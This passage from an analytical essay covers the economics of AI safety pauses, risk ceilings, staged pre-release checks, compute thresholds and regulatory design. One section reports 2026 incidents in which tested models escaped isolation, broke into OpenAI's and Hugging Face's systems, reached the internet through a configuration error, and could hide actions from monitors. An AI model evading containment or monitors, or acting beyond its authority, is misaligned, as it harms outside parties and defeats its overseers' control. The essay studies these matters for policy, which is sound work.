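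The expected pause varies widely around these averages, depending on the true risk. In the first row, it is 1.4 years if the true risk is 1%, 2.7 years at 20%, 4.9 years at 50% and 8.9 years at 99%. In the last row, it ranges from zero to 5.4 months. A developer that knew its system had a risk of only 1% would launch at once, so the 1.4-year delay comes from having to find out the risk.

The gains from testing look small, mainly, according to Bostrom, because he assumes tests that are infrequent and not very sensitive. In the first row, the developer would test after about two, seven and twenty months, and then not again until the sixth year. He adds that researchers could also learn from real tests what to repair.

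### Counting only people alive now

The most serious objection to Bostrom's argument is that it leaves out people not yet born. A 97% chance of killing everyone is acceptable in his first calculation because it compares only the remaining years of people now alive. If everyone dies, the calculated loss is 40 years per person, with nothing added for the loss of all future generations.

In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the expected share of humanity that dies, instead of the chance that everyone does. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97 of every 100 people would pass the test, because the three survivors would have about 4,200 years of life between them, compared with 4,000 for all hundred without the launch. Many people who would accept a dangerous operation for themselves would reject that trade on behalf of others.

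In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of existing people, and leaves the view that includes future generations to later work. He writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A note at the start of the online version adds that a judgement about the best date overall would have to include other important factors. His 2003 paper showed that, when future generations are included, very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely.

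The 97% figure applies only when the alternative is never to launch, so it is also not a recommendation to launch at that level of risk. If people can wait, and safety work halves the risk every year, Bostrom's best plan for a starting risk of 95% is to wait 4.8 years and launch when the risk is about 3.4%. But if safety work achieves nothing, he recommends launching immediately at 95% risk, at least before he adds discounting.

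Stating the scope makes the argument consistent, but the short pauses still don't guide someone who cares about future generations. Bostrom's outside hazard of 2.5% a year is the chance that an individual dies of any cause. The matching hazard for humanity is extinction from causes other than AI, which is presumably far less likely. Suppose it is 0.1% a year, a figure invented for illustration. Under Binder's rule, with a starting risk of 20% and Bostrom's schedule of safety progress, the best pause after AGI arrives then grows from 1.3 years to about 33. Safety progress is still fastest in the early months of the pause, so the case for pausing late holds up better than the case for pausing briefly.

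Even among people now alive, the best launch date differs from person to person. Bostrom points out that the old, the ill and the very poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one.

### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

In Bostrom's main calculation, a finished system adds no danger of its own until its developer launches it. He also tests a case in which the death rate doubles once AGI exists, which shortens some pauses considerably. For example, at a 20% starting risk with AGI available now, the best pause falls from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. The danger from a finished system awaiting launch is central to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* by the economist Li Gan (2026).

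Gan starts from four options for slowing the leading AI companies, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026. The first is a temporary pause on improving frontier capabilities, with all computing power going to customers. The second sets minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research. The third would require a company to use nine-month-old models for its own AI research. Under the fourth, a government could cap the existential risk each company creates, for example at 1% a month, and have outside assessors estimate it. This cap would work as a monthly check, since an estimate above the cap would force the company to slow down.

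A regulator might want to promise both a risk ceiling, which limits the chance of catastrophe per month, and a deadline for each new level of capability, meant to keep a rival from taking the lead. Gan asks when a regulator can keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research will be.

#### State hazard and step hazard

Gan's account covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He measures capability F on a scale from 0 to 1 between these points. The chance of catastrophe per month is:

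$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + q(F)\,v\right]e^{-S}$$

The state hazard, h(F), is the danger from each month that a system of capability F exists. The step hazard, q(F), is the danger from each unit of capability gained, and v is the speed at which capability rises. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves both hazards.

Slowing down leaves the total step hazard unchanged, because the developer still makes the same capability gains, but it adds months of state hazard. Delay without new safety knowledge can therefore increase risk. In one of Gan's examples, where safety research achieves nothing, a rule that cuts the share of computing power for capability research from 50% to 7.7% raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

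Gan bases his numbers on judgements from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control. A strict safety regime would cut this to about 40%, and a rival would need about a year to catch up. Gan assumes that the strict regime is equivalent to a twelve-month pause at the start, and works out how productive safety research must be to lower the risk to 40%. He finds that one month of research at the usual effort must remove 8.3% of all later danger, and he expresses other productivity values as fractions of this fitted value.

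#### Can a regulator keep both promises?

Gan sets the ceiling at 4.9% a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final system would be about 57 times the ceiling, so it would have to be halved 5.8 times. At the fitted productivity, with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole reduction takes 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed and 12 of delay. If productivity is less than 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

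Meeting this minimum is not enough, because the developer also needs computing power to improve capability. Gan therefore constructs a policy called learn-then-replay. For the first twelve months, the developer puts all its computing power into safety and leaves capability unchanged. It then follows the original development path exactly one year late. Since its computing power doubles every six months, it has four times as much at each stage as it would have had on the original schedule. The same capability research now takes 12.5% of the total instead of 50%, and the rest can go to safety.

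Learn-then-replay keeps both promises if the productivity of safety research is at least 0.69 of its fitted value. At exactly 0.69, it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed and the fitted productivity. Full speed would be even more dangerous at 0.69, so the actual reduction in risk is larger than the difference between those figures. Gan does not know whether another policy could keep both promises when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the fitted value.

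Customers would receive nothing until month 30, so they would lose all the value of AI services over the first two years and 13% of it over five years. The five-year loss is much smaller because computing power grows so fast that most of the value comes late. With strong enough evidence to rule out safety-research productivity below the fitted value, a regulator could require only 7.5 months of learning. The five-year loss would then be 4.1%, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 8%.

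Gan stresses that these figures follow from the AI Futures Project's judgements and are not estimates. Others give much lower chances of catastrophe, and he cites a 25% forecast of AI takeover by 2100 and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. When he reruns the calculation with a 5% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the results of 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion, from 4.9% to 0.18% a month. The fitted productivity is even more fragile because it depends on a judgement about a regime that nobody has tried and on Gan's translation of that regime into a pause. If the period took 36 months at full speed instead of 18, customers would lose 43% of five-year services under learn-then-replay.

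A ceiling on monthly risk can also raise the total chance of catastrophe when safety research is weak. Gan simulates a developer that slows down just enough to stay below the ceiling. If safety research is a quarter as productive as the fitted value, the developer falls 52 months behind, and the total chance of catastrophe is 20 percentage points higher than at full speed, because the low monthly risk lasts for so many more months. Even if the developer meets the deadline, a 4.9% monthly ceiling by itself guarantees only that the total chance stays below 77%.

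### What is a month of pause worth?

Gan's condition for when to pause has the same logic as Binder's rule. The net value of a short pause, per month, is:

$$gA - w$$

A pause is worthwhile as long as gA is greater than w, where g is the safety knowledge that a month of pause adds, A is all the danger that still lies ahead, and w is the state hazard of the system while the developer holds it. The product gA is the later danger that the new knowledge removes, and w is the exposure during the pause. The comparison assumes that the developer afterwards follows the same path it would have followed without the pause.

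At the start of Gan's period, A is 1.386, because a total hazard of that size corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. With usual safety effort, g is 0.086, and w is only 0.002 because the first system is not very dangerous. Pausing for a month at that point is therefore worth 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. A one-month pause is worth less later in the period, and after month 15.9 it does more harm than good, because by then the existing system is dangerous to hold and less danger remains for new knowledge to prevent.

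Gan's analysis favours an early pause, whereas Bostrom favours a late one, mainly because they make different assumptions about safety research. In Gan's main case, research on early systems is as productive as research on later ones, and all of its findings still apply to stronger systems. Bostrom assumes that research goes much faster once researchers have the actual system. Gan tests how much these assumptions matter by letting productivity triple over the period, letting half of the early knowledge become useless, or both. Each test includes a twelve-month pause with extra safety research.

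| Productivity of safety research | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Fall in the chance of catastrophe, starting at once | The same, starting in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Triples | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Constant | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Triples | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

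Only the last row clearly supports a later pause, and the gain from waiting is about 3 points. Month 9.2 is halfway through the period, but capability rises slowly at first, so by then the developer has covered less than a fifth of the distance to expert-level AI. Bostrom's pause comes after AGI exists, and he assumes a far bigger jump in research speed. His yearly fall in risk goes from 5% to 70%, which is a more than twentyfold rise in the continuous rate, compared with Gan's threefold rise.

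Gan also finds a case in which an early pause helps even if nobody learns anything. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the developer later spends less time at each of the more dangerous capability levels. A twelve-month pause of this kind at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 points, while one that begins after month 12.8 raises it. The result assumes that step hazard per unit of capability doesn't depend on how fast the developer moves. If catching up rapidly is more dangerous, as Bostrom warns, the benefit could disappear.

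#### When a ceiling rules out a late pause

A late pause may reduce total risk and still break a monthly ceiling. At full speed, the monthly risk in Gan's scenario passes the 4.9% ceiling after 13.1 months, nearly five months before development ends. A developer that waited until the final system existed would already have broken the ceiling. It would also have a system with a state hazard of 0.60 a month, which means a 45% chance of catastrophe within a month if safety work did not reduce the hazard.

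A pause that starts too early can also fail, because knowledge fades before the most dangerous systems arrive. In the case that most favours a later pause, productivity triples and half of early knowledge is lost. For that case, Gan finds the starting dates at which a twelve-month pause would satisfy each ceiling.

| Ceiling, hazard per month | Starting months that keep the promise | Best of these | Fall in the chance of catastrophe |
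|---|---|---|---|
| 0.049 | none | – | – |
| 0.15 | 13.5 to 15.8 | 13.5 | 43.2 points |
| 0.30 | 8.5 to 16.7 | 9.2 | 47.9 points |
| 0.50 | 0 to 17.2 | 9.2 | 47.9 points |

With a ceiling of 0.15, the developer has to start its pause more than four months later than it otherwise would and gives up 4.7 points of risk reduction. The pause must still start before month 15.8, when the danger passes the ceiling. At the original ceiling of 0.049, an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months, almost three times as long as the deadline allows.

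Bostrom's pause after AGI arrives is compatible with a strict ceiling only if a finished system is much less dangerous to hold than Gan assumes. Secure storage, narrow permissions and close monitoring would lower that danger and give the developer more time to study the finished system safely. If the system can do serious harm inside its developer's own data centres, the pause has to begin with a weaker system, and researchers have to hope that what they learn from it still applies to its successors.

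## At which stage is a check worth its cost?

Under Gan's ceiling, a developer must act before the most dangerous system exists, whereas Bostrom's schedule favors waiting until the developer can study the finished system. The timing of a single check involves the same trade-off, because an early check can prevent more of the harm but misses more of the dangerous models. To compare the two effects, we can split the base example's loss between the stages of a model's life.

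### One check, four places to put it

In the base example, the model has a 4% chance of being dangerous, and it brings a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 200 if it is dangerous. Now suppose that 10 of that loss occurs in training, 40 in internal use and 150 after release, while the whole gain still comes after release. These figures, like the others, are invented to illustrate the comparison.

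The developer can afford one check and abandons the model if the check flags it. Before we subtract its own cost, the check is worth:

$$V = p\,s\,L - (1-p)\,f\,B$$

Here p is the prior, s is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate (10% at every stage) and B is the gain of 10. L is the loss the developer can still prevent by abandoning the model. At each later stage, s rises because the developer has more to examine, but L shrinks.

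| Stage of the check | Detection rate | Loss still preventable | Gain from detection | Loss from false alarms | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15% | 200 | 1.20 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| Before internal use | 60% | 190 | 4.56 | 0.96 | 3.60 |
| Before release | 80% | 150 | 4.80 | 0.96 | 3.84 |
| After release | 95% | 30 | 1.14 | 0.96 | 0.18 |

The check before training is worth little because it misses 85% of the dangerous models. The check after release finds nearly all of them, but by then 120 of the 150 has already happened. (The last row treats the whole gain as still to come. If half of it had already arrived, a false alarm would lose half as much and the check would be worth 0.66.)

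Even a short delay can cancel out values this small. If a model earns its benefit evenly over the year before a successor replaces it, an eleven-day delay loses about 3% of that benefit. After allowing for the models the check stops, the expected loss is 0.26. That is more than the value of the check before training, but a small fraction of the value of either middle check. Testers can also do part of the check before release while the developer's staff are already using the model, an advantage the table leaves out.

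The two middle checks, before internal use and before release, are almost tied. The check before internal use would have the higher value if its detection rate were 64% instead of 60%, and nobody can measure a detection rate that precisely. The order also depends on where the harm falls. If 80 of the loss falls in internal use and 110 after release, the value of the check before release drops to 2.56, while that of the earlier check stays at 3.60. If 10 of the loss always falls in training, the earlier check has the higher value whenever the loss in internal use exceeds 47.5.

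A developer that hosts its model and can withdraw it quickly has more reason to check early. If quick withdrawal cuts the loss after release from 150 to 60, the check before internal use is worth 1.44 and the check before release is worth 0.96. The earlier check is worth more because a larger share of the remaining harm happens inside the company, where withdrawing the model from the market does not help.

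The developer may also be able to run the better test earlier, since the model is often much the same before internal use as before release, and part of the difference in detection comes from testers having had more time with it. If the developer delayed internal use until testers had finished the 80% test, the check would be worth 5.12 instead of 3.84. That gain would justify a delay that loses up to 15% of the benefit of a model that passes.

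### What a second check adds

A check before release is worth 3.84 on its own, but only about 1.06 if the developer has already made the check before internal use. The first check removes 60% of the dangerous models, which leaves a 1.6% chance that a dangerous one goes forward. The second check catches 80% of those and prevents a loss of 150 each time, for a gain of 1.92. It also wrongly stops a tenth of the remaining safe models, for a loss of 0.86. Together, the two checks are worth 4.66.

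This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. But testers may reuse the same questions and prompting methods, and a model that recognises one test may recognise the next. If the later test catches everything the earlier one does plus another 20 percentage points, it finds only half of the dangerous models the earlier one missed, and it adds 0.34. If it finds fewer than 36% of those missed models, it adds nothing.

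A third check, before training, is worth nothing because the developer's best response to a flag is to ignore it. A flag at that stage raises the probability of danger from 4% to 5.9%. That is too high for release without a test, but two better checks come later, and a developer that works backwards from them should start the run anyway. Stopping would lower the total value from 4.66 to 4.11.

Only about 0.4% of the models that pass both earlier checks are dangerous, so nearly all alarms from a check after release would be false. The developer should withdraw a model on such an alarm only if the false-alarm rate is below about 1.2%. An alarm that only starts an investigation can be useful even if it is much less accurate.

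The same applies before release. Two successive checks stop 19% of safe models if each flag is final. The developer could instead give every model flagged before internal use a second, independent test with the 80% detection rate, and abandon only the models that fail both. About 12% of models would need the extra test. The first stage would then be worth 3.55, slightly less than before, because the second test clears some dangerous models. But the first stage would stop only 1% of safe models, so more of them would reach the check before release, and the whole sequence would be worth 5.10 instead of 4.66. The extra test is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than about 3.7 per model tested.

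### A cheap filter, then a costly test

Regulators use the same design on a larger scale to decide which models to examine. They start with a filter, a cheap first measurement that can only lead to further testing. A false alarm therefore wastes the cost of a test but does not stop a useful model.

Suppose that of 100 new models, 10 are large and each have a 4% chance of being dangerous, while the other 90 are small and each have a 0.2% chance. All have the payoffs of the base example, and a test with an 80% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate costs 2 per model. As before, the test is worth 5.44 for a large model if it can still prevent the whole loss. It is worth nothing for a small model, because even a flagged one has only a 1.6% chance of being dangerous, below the 4.8% at which release stops being worthwhile.

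| Policy | Value of the results | Cost of testing | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test all 100 models | 54.4 | 200 | −145.6 |
| Test only the 10 large models | 54.4 | 20 | 34.4 |

The filter leaves out 31% of the expected danger, but extending this test to the small models would prevent none of it. A test with a false-alarm rate below about 3% would prevent some. In this example, testing is worthwhile once a model's chance of being dangerous exceeds about 1.9%, or 3.1% if the test costs 4 instead of 2.

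The main filter for AI models is training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that it is the best first filter available. A developer can estimate it from the model's design and the amount of data before training starts, so it can be used before there is a model to test. Companies that rent out chips can also verify it without learning the developer's secrets. Because large runs are expensive, the filter mostly selects companies that can afford the tests. Heim and Koessler estimate chip costs of about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ operations and about $70 million for one of 10²⁶.

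Compute is an indirect measure of risk. More compute usually lowers a model's prediction error, lower error usually brings more capability, and more capability usually brings more risk, but each relationship is loose. Heim and Koessler conclude that cruder measures should trigger cheaper and less final requirements, and that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. The invented example supports both conclusions. Koessler and colleagues similarly treat compute thresholds as an initial filter.

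The EU's AI Act is close to this design. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. It can also present evidence that its model does not pose such a risk, which works like a second test that clears a false alarm. A 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Lowering a threshold catches more dangerous models but burdens more developers of harmless ones. Heim and Koessler accept that regulators must keep adjusting the threshold, because better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute, while experience may show that models of a given size are harmless.

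Their advice on what to count has held up less well. They recommend counting only the compute used in pre-training, the long first run on large amounts of data, because later fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much. They also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, and suggest allowing for this with a safety margin in the threshold. By autumn 2026, OpenAI was asking for safety documentation before frontier runs of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. A filter that counts only pre-training compute gives no warning of what a model learns in that later stage.

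According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI proposed in December 2026 that developers prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. It would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and partly on other evaluations. Perplexity reflects capability more directly than compute does. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, whereas a chip provider can count operations. Perplexity may therefore be a useful second filter within one company, but a regulator that needs to treat companies alike would still have reason to start with compute.

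### Approval, withdrawal and liability together

The calculations so far fix the date of each check in advance. In *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022), a regulator keeps gathering evidence and decides when it has enough. The model is meant for drugs, aircraft and business practices rather than AI. A product is either good or bad for society. Before release, testing costs money and produces noisy evidence. After release, evidence keeps arriving at no direct cost, perhaps at a different speed, while the product does good or harm. The regulator can withdraw the product at no cost but cannot release it again.

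The best policy has three cut-offs for the probability that the product is bad. The regulator releases an untried product when the probability falls to the lowest cut-off, withdraws a released product when it rises to the middle one, and gives up on testing an unreleased product only when it rises to the highest. The same evidence can therefore be too weak to justify a release but strong enough to keep a product on sale. A regulator that withdraws a product loses the free evidence from its use, while one that postpones a release can keep testing.

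The withdrawal cut-off follows from their assumptions. Let a good product bring a benefit B each year, let a bad one do damage D each year, and let r be the discount rate. The regulator should withdraw when the probability that the product is bad reaches:

$$p_w = \frac{B(1+k)}{B + k(B+D)}, \qquad k(k+1) = \frac{2r}{\varphi^2}$$

The symbol φ measures how fast use reveals whether a product is good or bad. It is the average gap between a year's evidence from a good product and from a bad one, in standard deviations of that evidence. The following figures assume a benefit of 10 a year, damage of 200 a year and a discount rate of 4%.

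| Evidence from a year of use (φ) | Withdraw when the probability of harm reaches |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 42% |

With no evidence from use, the cut-off equals the break-even point of the base example. Better evidence raises it, because a regulator that will soon know the truth can keep a doubtful product a little longer. This holds only if damage builds up steadily and stops when the product is withdrawn. Applying the last row to an AI system that could cause a single catastrophe, or to a model whose weights are public, would be very dangerous.

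Henry and colleagues then add a firm that pays for the tests and earns the same income whether the product is good or bad. Without rules, the firm would release the product immediately and never withdraw it. Society has three tools to change this: approval before release, compulsory withdrawal after release, and liability, which charges the firm for each period that a harmful product stays on sale.

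Liability alone is enough if the firm collects the entire benefit of a good product, because a firm that also pays for all the harm makes the same choices as society. Suppose instead that the firm collects only 6 of a benefit of 10. A charge of 126 a year turns its income from a harmful product into a loss of 120. Its gains and losses are then both 60% of society's, so it withdraws the product at the right time. But it still pays the full cost of testing, so it gives up on testing too soon and also releases too early. Full liability, a charge of 206, makes the firm release too late and withdraw too soon, and it still gives up on testing too soon.

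The best mix of approval rules, withdrawal rules and liability depends on how much of the benefit goes to other people. When that share is modest, the regulator should set approval and withdrawal at the levels it would choose for itself, and use some liability to discourage the firm from pursuing unpromising products for too long. When the share is large, the firm tests too little even without liability, so Henry and colleagues recommend dropping liability and making both approval and withdrawal more lenient than society would otherwise want, because stricter rules would discourage the firm from testing at all.

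They find a similar pattern in practice. Liability is the main check on ordinary products, aircraft face both liability and fairly lenient certification, and drugs rely on clinical trials. The Boeing 737 MAX was certified 394 days after its first flight, while drugs take about twelve years from early testing to approval. The comparison does not prove that regulators struck the right balance, and two 737 MAX aircraft later crashed.

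If its developers collect only a small part of its benefits, frontier AI would seem to belong with drugs, which would point to lenient approval and no liability. But Henry and colleagues treat withdrawal as free in their main model. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, examine activities that are costly to undo and whose effects become known only once they are under way. They find conditions under which a regulator should commit to not reopening its decision. Such an approval is in effect the last check, like the one before a developer publishes a model's weights.

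Approval also has practical requirements. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, write that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can run its system because it can identify the product and the firms, knows most of the ways a drug can go wrong, and can see that firms are carrying out tests. They expect a simple copy of this system to fit frontier AI badly, partly because the product is hard to define. A drug molecule stays the same from its trials to the pharmacy, but a developer keeps changing a model between stages, so a clean result before internal use may be weak evidence about the version that the developer releases.

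Drug regulation offers one precedent for early checks. American firms need regulatory clearance before they test a new drug on people, as well as approval before they sell it. The first clearance exists because trials can injure people. In their model, by contrast, Henry and colleagues assume that testing before release costs money but harms nobody. Several incidents in 2026 showed that testing frontier AI before release can harm people.

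### Harm before release in 2026

A check can itself cause harm before a model is released. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards reduced so that testers could see their full abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

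A second incident occurred during training on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, for eleven days according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. California sued the company in November. The state's attorney general alleges that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

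The number of incidents is weak evidence of how much of a dangerous model's total harm would occur before release. All of these incidents were far from catastrophic, and the 80 incidents are alleged in a lawsuit. They do show that some of the harm occurs during training and testing, and that it can affect outsiders. The base example assigns only 10 of the total loss of 200 to training and testing.

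The comparison changes when a larger share of the loss comes early. If 60 of the loss falls in training and testing, 40 in internal use and 100 after release, the check before internal use is worth 2.40 and the check before release 2.24. Checking the partly trained model before it starts reinforcement learning and the riskiest tests also becomes attractive. If all 60 of the training and testing loss still lies ahead at that point, this check is worth more than either of the others once its detection rate exceeds 42%. A check before any training begins is still worth only 0.24, because moving the harm earlier does not improve a forecast.

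OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for a check at almost exactly this point. It proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but the company calls that an "aspirational north star" and admits that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. The proposal goes further than OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which required safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and during development only for those that reached "Critical".

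Outside evaluators are also moving to earlier stages. According to ITPro, OpenAI has signed agreements with four organisations. The independent tester METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. The value of this work depends on whether a bad finding can lead OpenAI to stop the run.

Instead of trying harder to detect dangerous models, a developer can make early stages less harmful, for example by cutting the training systems off from the internet. If this lowers the loss in training and testing from 60 to 10, it is worth 0.04 × 50 = 2.0, almost as much as the best single check, and it causes no false alarms. It also leaves less harm for an early check to prevent. However, isolation can fail, as it did twice in 2026. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety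 organisation, had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) combines these measures. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. In research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it is less certain that the model will behave well. OpenAI acknowledges that the new requirements slow down releases.

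OpenAI says it holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Such a decision may be a false alarm, but a developer never sees how a model it withholds would have behaved in public, so it learns little about its false-alarm rate from these models.

Several reviews in a row would be wasteful if each flag ended a project, as the third check in the base example showed. OpenAI's flags have mostly led to pauses and repairs. InfoCom's report gives another example of how long a delay can be: Anthropic postponed pre-training new frontier models by six weeks, though it said the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident. If each flag in the original base example led to a six-week investigation that settled whether the model was dangerous, a false alarm would lose about 1.15 instead of 10.

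| Stage of the check | Value if a flag ends the project | Value if a flag leads to a six-week investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.24 | 1.09 |
| Before internal use | 3.60 | 4.45 |
| Before release | 3.84 | 4.69 |
| After release | 0.18 | 1.03 |

A check before training would now add about 0.12 to the value of the two middle checks, instead of nothing. The improvement comes entirely from false alarms doing less damage, and it disappears if six weeks is not enough to find out whether a flag was right. In that case the developer must either release a model it still suspects or keep extending the delay.

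METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies' safety policies already set times for evaluation before deployment, during training and after deployment, although each policy takes its own approach. A calculation like this one would also need the companies to estimate how the expected harm divides between the stages and how likely each check is to detect a problem. Ziosi and colleagues note that the use of established risk-analysis methods for frontier AI remains fairly limited. None of the models discussed so far compares checks at all five stages. Bova and colleagues study detection, Gans studies adoption, and Gan studies pauses during a run towards expert-level AI.

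## What changes when the developer decides and knows more?

The calculations so far count gains and losses to society. Gans, like Acemoglu and Lensman, works out what a planner acting for everyone should do. In practice, the developer usually decides whether to test, wait or release, and its gains and losses differ from society's.

Suppose the developer in the base example collects 6 of the 10 that a safe model is worth. If the model is dangerous, the developer bears only 10 of the 200 loss, through lost sales, lawsuits and a damaged reputation, and outsiders bear the rest. The table compares immediate release, the 80% test, and a one-period wait that reveals whether the model is dangerous but loses a fifth of the benefit.

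| Choice | Value to society | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 1.60 | 5.36 |
| Test, and withhold a flagged model | 7.04 | 5.10 |
| Wait one period, then decide | 7.68 | 4.61 |

The developer ranks the three choices in the opposite order to society. It would also release a flagged model. A flag raises the chance of danger to 25%, but release is still worth 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 10 = 2 to the developer, so it gains nothing from even a free test. The developer would withhold a flagged model only if it bore at least 18 of the loss.

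A rival widens the gap between what waiting is worth to the developer and what it is worth to society. If waiting lets the rival take most of the customers, the developer's gain from a safe model might fall from 6 to 2, and waiting would then be worth only 1.92 to the developer. Society loses much less, because those customers get a similar system from the rival.

The developer also sees test results first and chooses which to publish. Outsiders therefore have to make rules for a company that may know more than they do.

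### How a firm times its own launch

Gries and Naudé (2022), in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, apply real-options analysis to a firm that is trying to build AGI. At every moment the firm can launch what it has, keep investing or give up. The profit it could earn from a launch jumps up after a breakthrough and down after a backlash, such as strict new regulation. The firm launches when this profit reaches a threshold that contains the same factor as Dixit and Pindyck's rule, β/(β − 1), multiplied by everything the firm has spent on research so far. (This last part is questionable. The firm cannot recover past spending by waiting, so that spending should not affect the launch date.)

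The option to wait has value for this firm, but the firm counts harm to outsiders only if it reduces profit. Gries and Naudé find that, under some conditions, a firm that expects good news after a launch to outweigh bad news launches sooner, with a prototype that may be imperfect and carry safety risks. They suggest that governments could make firms wait until quality is satisfactory by threatening the profits of a premature launch.

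*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) adds the firm's control over information. The firm privately observes the technical state of its product. It can change that state with a cheap, easily reversed patch or with an expensive pivot, such as a new base model, that is harder to reverse. The firm patches when the state falls to a lower trigger, pivots when it rises to an upper one, and otherwise waits. Outsiders learn about performance and safety only from noisy results, which the firm publishes as often as it chooses.

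If the firm can adjust its publication schedule easily enough, its best policy includes short, announced periods of silence just before it acts. Buhai therefore predicts that published results will become less frequent before a major release and then arrive in a burst. Because the firm announces the silence, it is not a sign of bad news in this model. But anyone who relies on published results will have the most out-of-date evidence just before the step that is hardest to reverse. Buhai derives this prediction from theory and proposes testing it on companies' release notes and evaluation reports.

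### A developer that learns in private

In their 2024 paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo ask what a regulator should do if it cannot know what a developer will learn, how fast, or whether there is anything to learn. The technology is either beneficial or harmful. The developer raises its level, which could stand for the computing power used in training, and cannot lower it again. Both sides start with the same estimate of the chance of harm, but only the developer receives news afterwards. As in their 2026 paper, a developer with the same news as the regulator always wants to develop the technology at least as far as the regulator does.

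#### Weak optimism

An invented example shows why private learning can be dangerous. If the technology is beneficial, the public and the developer each gain an amount equal to its level, l. If it is harmful, the public loses 1.5 × l² and the developer loses 0.5 × l². The chance of harm starts at 10%, and the highest possible level is 20. If no new information arrives, the public does best when development stops at level 3, and the developer does best when it stops at level 9.

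Suppose the developer has reached level 9 and receives reassuring news. It wants to continue if the news lowers the chance of harm at all, but the public would want to continue only if the chance fell below 3.6%. Koh and Sanguanmoo call the range between these two thresholds "weak optimism". In this range, the developer would continue, but a regulator with the same news would stop.

Suppose bad news about a harmful technology arrives slowly above level 9, just often enough that its absence keeps the developer willing to continue. If none has arrived by level 20, the chance of harm has fallen to 4.8%. The developer will have discovered and stopped 55% of harmful technologies before that level. Yet the public expects to lose 23.9, compared with 4.1 if the developer had learned nothing and stopped at level 9. The loss is larger because the developer, hearing no bad news, takes the other 45%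 of harmful technologies to level 20, where each does almost five times as much damage as at level 9.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, for a wide class of rules, the worst case always has this form. They think this form is natural for rare, extreme harms, such as a pandemic caused by biotechnology, because each year without a disaster makes the technology look safer. A tax proportional to the level of development does not prevent the worst case, because the developer then needs stronger reassurance to continue but still gets it.

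#### A fixed fee and a hard limit

The rule with the best worst-case result is a single fee to take part, followed by a hard limit on the level of development. The limit maximises the two sides' combined expected gains, given the starting estimate of harm. The fee equals the developer's expected gain at that limit. In the example, the limit is 4.5 and the fee is 3.04.

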